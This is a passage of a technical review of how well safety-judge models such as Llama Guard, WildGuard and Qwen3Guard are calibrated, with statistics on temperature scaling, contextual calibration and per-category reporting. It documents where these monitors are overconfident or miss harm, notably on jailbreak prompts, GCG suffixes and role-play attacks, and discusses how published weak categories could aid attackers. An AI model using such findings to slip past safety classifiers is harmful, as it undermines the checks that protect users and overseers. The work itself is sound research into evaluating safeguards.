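Scaling reduced ECE on jailbreaks only slightly. The published average on jailbreak prompts fell from 54.0% to 52.1%, or from 50.8% to 49.1% with WildGuard included. The average on responses to jailbreaks fell from 20.3% to 18.1% (the paper prints 17.1%, but its rows average 18.1%). ECE also still varied widely by response model. After scaling, WildGuard's ECE was 6.7% on Qwen's responses and 34.6% on Koala's.

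Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues only searched for temperatures up to 5, and five of Hu's six chat models needed higher ones. The choice of fitting data also mattered. When Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for the three Llama Guard models on 100 items from WildGuard's training data, ECE on WildGuard's test prompts improved much more than with the XSTest temperatures. For the first Llama Guard, it fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% for the XSTest temperature. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuard temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

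Even with the right data, a calibration error of 16% to 20% remained on prompts. This may be because about 93% of the first Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts on these prompts were right, but only 67% of its "safe" ones were. Temperature scaling treats equal logit differences alike, whichever label they favour, so it can't raise confidence in one label and lower it in the other.

New input formats cause similar problems. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on prompts, responses, conversations and logs of AI agents, and fitted a temperature on validation data of the same kinds. They then tested it on agent logs in an unfamiliar format and on two benchmarks that supply a policy with each input. ECE was 22.4% on the agent logs and 20.7% and 12.3% on the benchmarks, compared with 26.4%, 38.1% and 25.4% for a version with no calibration. The size of the gain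 is uncertain because the two versions may have been trained separately. Their F1 scores differed by two points on one benchmark, which a temperature cannot cause.

### Corrections that can change labels

Two other methods in the audit by Liu and colleagues need no labels. Both try to remove a judge's lean towards one answer.

Contextual calibration gives the judge an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each label. It then divides the label probabilities on real inputs by these values and renormalises. WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 0.995 probability of being safe, so the method divides its "safe" probabilities by 0.995 and its "unsafe" ones by 0.005. This raises an unsafe probability of 0.01 to 0.67, which flips the label to "unsafe". The correction is equivalent to lowering the threshold on the original unsafe probability from 0.5 to 0.005.

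This correction cut WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of the prompts are harmless. A judge that flagged everything with certainty would have an ECE of 0% on the first set and 69% on the second. Testing the correction only on harmful prompts would therefore make WildGuard seem almost perfectly calibrated.

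The jailbreak prompts show the same effect, because the requests behind them are all harmful.

| Guard model | Blank prompt rated safe | Jailbreak ECE before | After temperature scaling | After contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
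| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

Contextual calibration lowered ECE for the five models that lean towards "safe" on a blank prompt and raised it for the one that leans towards "unsafe". The gains mostly reflect a push towards "unsafe", although Liu and colleagues call the method impressively effective for prompts. On the five prompt sets that mix harmful and harmless items, average ECE rose from 18.8% to 20.7%. Excluding WildGuard, it fell slightly, from 19.0% to 18.1%.

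Batch calibration replaces the blank input with a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and divides each input's label probabilities by their batch averages. The judge then flags every item whose unsafe probability is above the batch average, so the threshold depends on the mix of categories in the batch. If all the prompts in a batch are harmful and their average is 0.95, a prompt at 0.90 becomes "safe". On SimpleSafetyTests, which has only harmful prompts, the method raised average ECE from 16.2% to 35.1%.

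### An audit of transfers between domains

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well a correction fitted on one kind of task works on another. Thirteen language models stated the probability that each answer was correct, for 40 answers in each of eight domains. The domains included mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and code, but none concerned safety. For every ordered pair of domains, they fitted a correction on 24 answers from the source domain and tested it on 24 from the target. Including a repeat on answers from a second model, they ran 1,176 transfers.

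They compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling. Platt scaling multiplies the logit difference by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also correct a bias towards one label. The table covers the main 448 transfers, with eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature from one other domain | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
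| Temperature from all other domains | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature from 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |

A temperature fitted on 16 labels from the target domain did best, but the intervals are wide. The interval for the share of transfers made worse was 0% to 24% with that temperature and 2% to 26% with a temperature from one other domain. The ECEs are also inflated, since even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.14 on 24 answers in four bins.

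This audit makes the temperatures look more effective than they are. The best correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Much of the gain probably came from moving badly overconfident probabilities towards 0.5, which helps weak judges in any domain. Four stronger judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, started from a better score of 0.299. For them, Platt scaling fitted on another domain made results worse in 55% of transfers.

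The accuracy gap, the difference between domains in the share of answers that are correct, was a weak predictor of bad transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 on the second model's answers. For a safety judge, the accuracy gap corresponds to a difference in base rate.

Afrin and Shihab give an example of why it fails. A judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. Those probabilities are right in the source domain and in one target domain. In a second target domain, 75% of the answers at 0.25 are correct, and 25% of those at 0.75. In each of the three domains, half the answers are correct, so the gap is zero for both targets, but the calibration error is 0 in the first target and 0.5 in the second.

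A large difference in accuracy between domains proves that the judge is miscalibrated in the target domain if its average probability has not moved with accuracy. Suppose the average probability matches accuracy in the source domain. If accuracy is 0.30 higher in the target but the average probability is only 0.05 higher, the calibration error there must be at least 0.25. Afrin and Shihab's test rejects a transfer when this minimum error exceeds a tolerance, after allowing for sampling noise. With 16 target labels, it never rejected a transfer. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, it rejected 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded 0.10. A team with 16 labels would do better to use them to fit a temperature.

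### Opposite gaps need opposite temperatures

Suppose a judge gives 9,800 ordinary items and 200 jailbreaks the same logit difference of 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. It is right on 95% of the ordinary items and 60% of the jailbreaks. A temperature of 0.68 calibrates the ordinary items, and 4.9 calibrates the jailbreaks. Fitting one temperature to all 10,000 items gives 0.71.

| | No correction | T = 0.71 (pooled fit) | T = 4.9 (jailbreak fit) |
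|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap, ordinary items | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Signed gap, jailbreaks | +0.28 | +0.34 | 0 |
| Pooled ECE | 0.06 | 0 | 0.34 |

The pooled fit brings pooled ECE to zero but makes calibration worse on jailbreaks. A temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, so it can't lower confidence in one category and raise it in another. No formula that uses only the confidence could fix this example, because both categories start at 0.88. If their confidence values differed, a more flexible curve could adjust them differently.

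Temperature scaling also can't lower a judge's confidence in its verdict below 0.5, so it can't calibrate a category where most verdicts are wrong, such as one of the adversarial transformations that Yang and colleagues tested. Only a correction that changes some of the judge's verdicts could calibrate such a category.

### Fitting by category

The direct remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each category. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) starts this way, fitting one temperature to each domain's labelled data. For a category whose verdicts all have the same confidence, this amounts to estimating the judge's accuracy in that category. If the true accuracy is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.12 with 16 labels, 0.05 with 100 and 0.015 with 1,000. A judge that is right 95% of the time will make no mistakes in 44% of samples of 16 labelled items,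 and fitting to such a sample makes the judge overconfident by pushing the temperature towards zero and the confidence towards 1. Checking the result requires further labels.

Shrinkage makes it safer to fit corrections to small samples. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) groups similar inputs and fits a correction to each group, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the group's parameters and a shared set. The penalty keeps a group with few labels near the shared correction but lets a group with many move away from it. The drawback for rare jailbreaks is that ordinary items dominate the shared correction. In the example of opposite gaps, shrinkage would pull the jailbreak temperature from 4.9 towards 0.71, and the judge would remain overconfident on jailbreaks until there were enough jailbreak labels to outweigh the penalty.

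Multicalibration algorithms suit overlapping categories, such as a harm topic and an attack method, but they too need labelled items from every group, including the rare ones. They can also change the judge's verdicts by moving an item's predicted probability of being unsafe across 0.5.

All three approaches assume that the judge's operator knows each input's category. The operator usually knows which model wrote a response and can estimate the harm topic, but has to rely on a detector to guess the attack method, and the detector makes errors. Suppose it catches 80% of the 200 jailbreaks and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,800 ordinary items. It then flags 356 items, of which only 160 are jailbreaks, and the judge is right on 79% of the 356. The analyst should fit the temperature to the flagged items, since the operator can identify that group at run time. The judge is then calibrated on the group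 as a whole, but is still overconfident by 0.19 on the jailbreaks in it. The 40 jailbreaks that the detector missed get the ordinary temperature, and the judge is overconfident on them by 0.35.

Other methods predict a temperature from the input. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) does this for image classifiers. It groups images with similar features and fits a temperature to each group, or learns a function from features to temperature. The multi-domain method also trains a model to predict the temperature for unseen inputs. In Pham and colleagues' tests, Thermometer, a method of this kind, had an ECE of 9.1%, 12.6% and 9.0% on the three new benchmarks, well below the ECE with a single temperature. Their own approach, which penalises miscalibration during training, had an ECE of 7.9%, 10.0% and 5.9%.

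None of these methods can guarantee calibration on a new attack without labels from it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two target domains that look identical until someone labels them, though 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any probability the judge gives is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two. Weighting the labelled source items to resemble the target didn't help in their audit, because a classifier could tell source and target texts apart almost perfectly, which left no similar items to give more weight. Prompts with a GCG suffix would probably pose the same problem, since few ordinary requests look like them.

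## What developers publish and what a report by category needs

An operator who wants to know whether a judge's confidence is reliable on jailbreaks will probably look first at the developer's model card or technical report. In 2024, Liu and colleagues urged developers to include calibration in these documents.

### What the cards and papers report

Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the model card for Llama Guard 4, gives recall, false-alarm rate and F1 on Meta's own test set. For English text, the judge caught 69% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Both figures are averages over 13 harm categories with equal weight, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. But the card has no figure for any single category. An average recall of 69% could come from a judge that catches 69% of harmful responses in every category, or from one that catches none in one category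 and 75% in each of the other twelve. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, and it recommends more complex systems for uses that are very sensitive to these hazards. The card doesn't show how much worse the judge does on these three categories, or whether its confidence drops accordingly.

The Qwen3Guard technical report (Qwen, 2025) gives F1 for 14 English benchmarks and about 40 languages, and charts how well the judge identifies the harm category of unsafe items. The judge did well on most categories but not on copyright, which is rare. Because the chart covers only unsafe items, it doesn't show how often the judge flags harmless text in any category.

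OpenAI recommends its gpt-oss-safeguard models for classifying content against a policy the user supplies. But the safety metrics in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describe how the models behave as chatbots, which is not their intended use, and do not cover their verdicts as judges.

Three papers from 2026 that introduce new guard models report ECE. In the table, "not found" means that a search of the document found no such figure, and "not examined" means that the comparison does not cover that item.

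| Judge | Error rates by harm category | Any calibration measure | Calibration by harm category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Not found; one average over 13 categories | Not found | Not found |
| Qwen3Guard | Not found; chart of category names for unsafe items | Not found | Not found |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's guard models | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
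| ResponseGuard (July 2026) | Not examined | ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling | Not examined |
| LLaDA-Guard (September 2026) | Not examined | ECE and share of confident errors | Not examined |
| UniGuard (October 2026) | Not examined | ECE on three benchmarks | Not examined |

According to the table, the documents for two widely used guard models contain no evidence on calibration in any category. The table can't show what developers in general publish.

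The published ECEs for Qwen3Guard come from competitors. Lek and colleagues found its ECE substantially higher than that of their own LLaDA-Guard. Pham and colleagues report that UniGuard's average ECE on three unfamiliar kinds of input was about 8%, which was 35 points lower than the smallest Qwen3Guard's, so the latter must have been about 43%. Both groups have an interest in a poor result for Qwen3Guard, and Pham and colleagues tested it on formats and policies it was not built for.

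### What each category's entry should contain

Hu comes closest to a usable report, giving miss rates, false-alarm rates and ECE on every benchmark for the six general chat models, but only averages over the benchmarks for the four guard models. The ECEs by benchmark have no intervals or noise floors, and Hu did not break results down by social group or dialect.

The table below shows what a fuller report might contain, for three categories and an invented judge.

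| | Ordinary requests | Role-play jailbreaks | GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Base rate | 5% | 40% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 80% | 85% |
| Miss rate | 10% (5 of 50) | 35% (28 of 80) | 20% (6 of 30) |
| False-alarm rate | 4% (35 of 950) | 10% (12 of 120) | 0% (0 of 10) |
| Mean confidence | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Signed gap | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 95% interval for signed gap | −0.002 to 0.022 | 0.07 to 0.19 | −0.04 to 0.18 |
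| ECE, five equal-mass bins | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Noise floor | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The judge is clearly overconfident on role-play jailbreaks. On GCG suffixes, it could be anywhere from slightly underconfident to 18 points overconfident, and its ECE of 0.10 is barely above the noise floor. The counts in brackets matter because a false-alarm rate of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

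To get the interval for the signed gap, an analyst subtracts correctness (1 or 0) from each verdict's confidence. The mean of these differences is the signed gap, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. If the sample contains no errors, this interval is far too narrow, and the analyst should use an exact binomial interval for accuracy instead.

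Intervals for ECE are harder to interpret. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) publishes them for seven models on ATBench, a set of agent logs. One model has an ECE of 0.076 with an interval from 0.064 to 0.141, which extends about five times as far above the estimate as below it. Bootstrap intervals for ECE tend to be lopsided like this. The signed gap avoids this problem because chance errors in either direction average out.

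A judge can still have problems when its signed gap is near zero. On ordinary requests, 915 of the example judge's 920 "safe" verdicts are right, but only 45 of its 80 "unsafe" verdicts are. An operator who plans to set a threshold therefore also needs the gap between mean unsafe probability and base rate. Lek and colleagues add another useful figure, the share of items that the judge gets wrong with a confidence above 0.9. Human reviewers who checked only the least confident verdicts would probably never see these mistakes.

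A reliability diagram is worth printing once each bin holds about 100 verdicts. At a confidence of 0.9, a point based on 100 verdicts has a standard error of 0.03. With 20 verdicts per bin, the standard error is 0.07 and the shape of the curve is mostly noise.

The report should also state the source of the confidence, the prompt, the version of the judge and any setting that changes its labels. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis prompts, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat. An ECE for this judge means little unless the report explains how the "controversial" label was handled.

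### How many labels it takes

The noise-floor formula gives the number of labels needed to estimate ECE in each category. The table assumes five bins and a typical spread s of 0.3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9.

| Noise floor | Labels per category | Labels for 13 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 115 | 1,500 |
| 0.03 | 320 | 4,160 |
| 0.02 | 720 | 9,360 |
| 0.01 | 2,880 | 37,440 |

Measured ECE varies around the floor from sample to sample, so a result is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds roughly 0.08 with 115 labels, or 0.03 with 720.

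For small categories, the signed gap is a better main figure than ECE. With 100 labels and s = 0.3, its standard error is 0.3/√100 = 0.03, so the 95% interval is about ±0.06. The floor for a five-bin ECE on the same labels is 0.054. The signed gap can miss errors that cancel between confidence levels, but it nearly equals ECE for judges that are overconfident throughout, as most judges in the audits were.

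The standard error grows when a judge is miscalibrated. If its confidence is 0.9 but its accuracy is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4, and detecting the 0.10 gap four times out of five takes about 125 labels.

Estimating error rates can require more labels than estimating calibration. If 10 of the 100 items in a category are harmful, the miss rate is calculated from those 10 alone, so a miss rate of 20% has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

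A random sample of 1,000 items contains about ten from a category that makes up 1% of traffic, which gives the signed gap in that category a standard error of 0.095. Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing the number of items per category in advance and drawing them at random within each category.

The pooled figure then needs reweighting to match the traffic. If W is a category's share of traffic, the pooled signed gap is the sum of W × gap over the categories, and its standard error is

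√(Σ W² × s² / n)

where s and n are the category's own. Suppose the analyst labels 900 ordinary items and 100 from the 1% category. The standard error in the rare category drops from 0.095 to 0.03, while that of the pooled gap rises only from 0.0095 to 0.0099. The rare category gains a usable estimate at almost no cost to the pooled one.

Labeling the same number of items in every category would be a mistake if one category dominates traffic. If 13 categories have 100 labels each and one category makes up 88% of traffic, the pooled gap has a standard error of 0.026, because it depends almost entirely on that category's 100 labels. Raising that category to 1,000 labels lowers the standard error to 0.008 and brings the total to 2,200 labels.

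Stratifying requires knowing each item's category before anyone labels it. A developer who builds a test set from known attacks has this information, but an operator sampling live traffic has to rely on an imperfect detector.

### Testing 13 categories at once

If a judge is perfectly calibrated in all 13 categories and the analyst computes an independent, uncorrected 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero and wrongly indicates miscalibration is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

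The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of categories. Each interval becomes a 99.6% interval and extends 2.89 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the categories overlap. With 100 labels and s = 0.3, the interval widens from ±0.06 to ±0.09. In the example report, the interval for role-play jailbreaks becomes 0.05 to 0.21, which still excludes zero. Detecting a true gap of 0.10 four times out of five takes about 220 labels instead of 125.

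Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer categories. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, the thresholds are 0.0038, 0.0042 and 0.0045, so Holm's method flags two categories and Bonferroni's flags only the first.

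A correction makes it easier to miss real problems, and in safety work a missed problem may do more harm than a false alarm. A report can print both the corrected and uncorrected intervals. An operator could then collect more labels for any category that fails only the uncorrected test.

### Objections to reporting by category

About 1,300 labels would give a signed gap for each of 13 categories, slightly fewer than the 1,400 items in Hu's benchmark. Qwen trained its judge on more than 1.19 million examples, but language models produced many of those labels, and careful human labels cost much more each. Developers may already have done some of the work. Meta's averages give 13 categories equal weight, so Meta must have the data to compute error rates for each. Qwen annotated a test set by harm category and would mainly need to add harmless items. Cost is a stronger objection for rare attacks,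 because finding examples can cost more than labelling them.

An apparent calibration error may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. Jeon and colleagues had seven automatic judges label 563,216 responses, and the judges agreed little: Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.23. Kappa fell to 0.095 on decomposition attacks, so labels may be least reliable in the categories that matter most. Dropping disputed items makes a judge look better than it would in use. The F1 of Jeon and colleagues' smaller encoder rose from 0.547 to 0.800 when they kept only test items on which the judges largely agreed.

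It is better to keep the disputed items and show how much they affect the result. Suppose labellers disagree on 20 of the 200 role-play jailbreaks, and the judge is counted as wrong on 12 of them. If all 12 verdicts were in fact right, the signed gap would fall from 0.13 to 0.07. If instead the other eight verdicts were wrong, it would rise to 0.17. The judge is overconfident across this range. If the range had included zero, the report should have called the result unresolved.

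Safety judges differ in the harm categories they use. Llama Guard 4 has 14, including one for specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Qwen3Guard has nine and lacks that category. It puts hate speech and misinformation about ethics into one category of unethical acts. Meta left competitors out of its evaluation because their policies differ from its own. Some judges have no fixed list of categories. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists gpt-oss-safeguard, PolyGuard and an NVIDIA guard model as accepting custom risk categories.

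This is a good reason not to rank judges by harm topic, but a developer can still report on its own categories for its users. Comparisons between judges can use attack method, language or response model, which don't depend on a harm taxonomy. The true labels still depend on a policy, so the report has to name that policy.

Hu acknowledges that results by category could help an adversary find a judge that under-flags a particular harm, but points out that the models and benchmarks are already public. Anyone can run an open-weight judge on a few hundred prompts and find its weak categories, so withholding the results mainly keeps operators uninformed. This argument is weaker for a closed system that limits or monitors queries. Its developer could publish results for broad attack families, withhold the prompts and share the details with customers and auditors. Even broad results would help an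 attacker to some extent, and a developer may reasonably fix a severe weakness before publishing it.

When categories are chosen after seeing the results, a critic can search for a judge's worst category, and a developer can merge a bad category into a good one. The critic can find a gap by chance even if the judge is calibrated in every category. With 13 calibrated categories and 100 labels in each, the largest signed gap will typically be about 0.06 in either direction. The remedy is to fix the list of categories before testing, publish all of them, and use new items to retest any category discovered later. Hu also released every judge's verdict and confidence for each item, which lets others regroup the results.

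Qwen's headline average for Qwen3Guard uses whichever of the model's two modes scored higher on each benchmark, a choice made after the results were known. For the largest version on English prompts, this gives an average F1 of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best older judge in the comparison. Either mode alone averages about 86, which is below PolyGuard.
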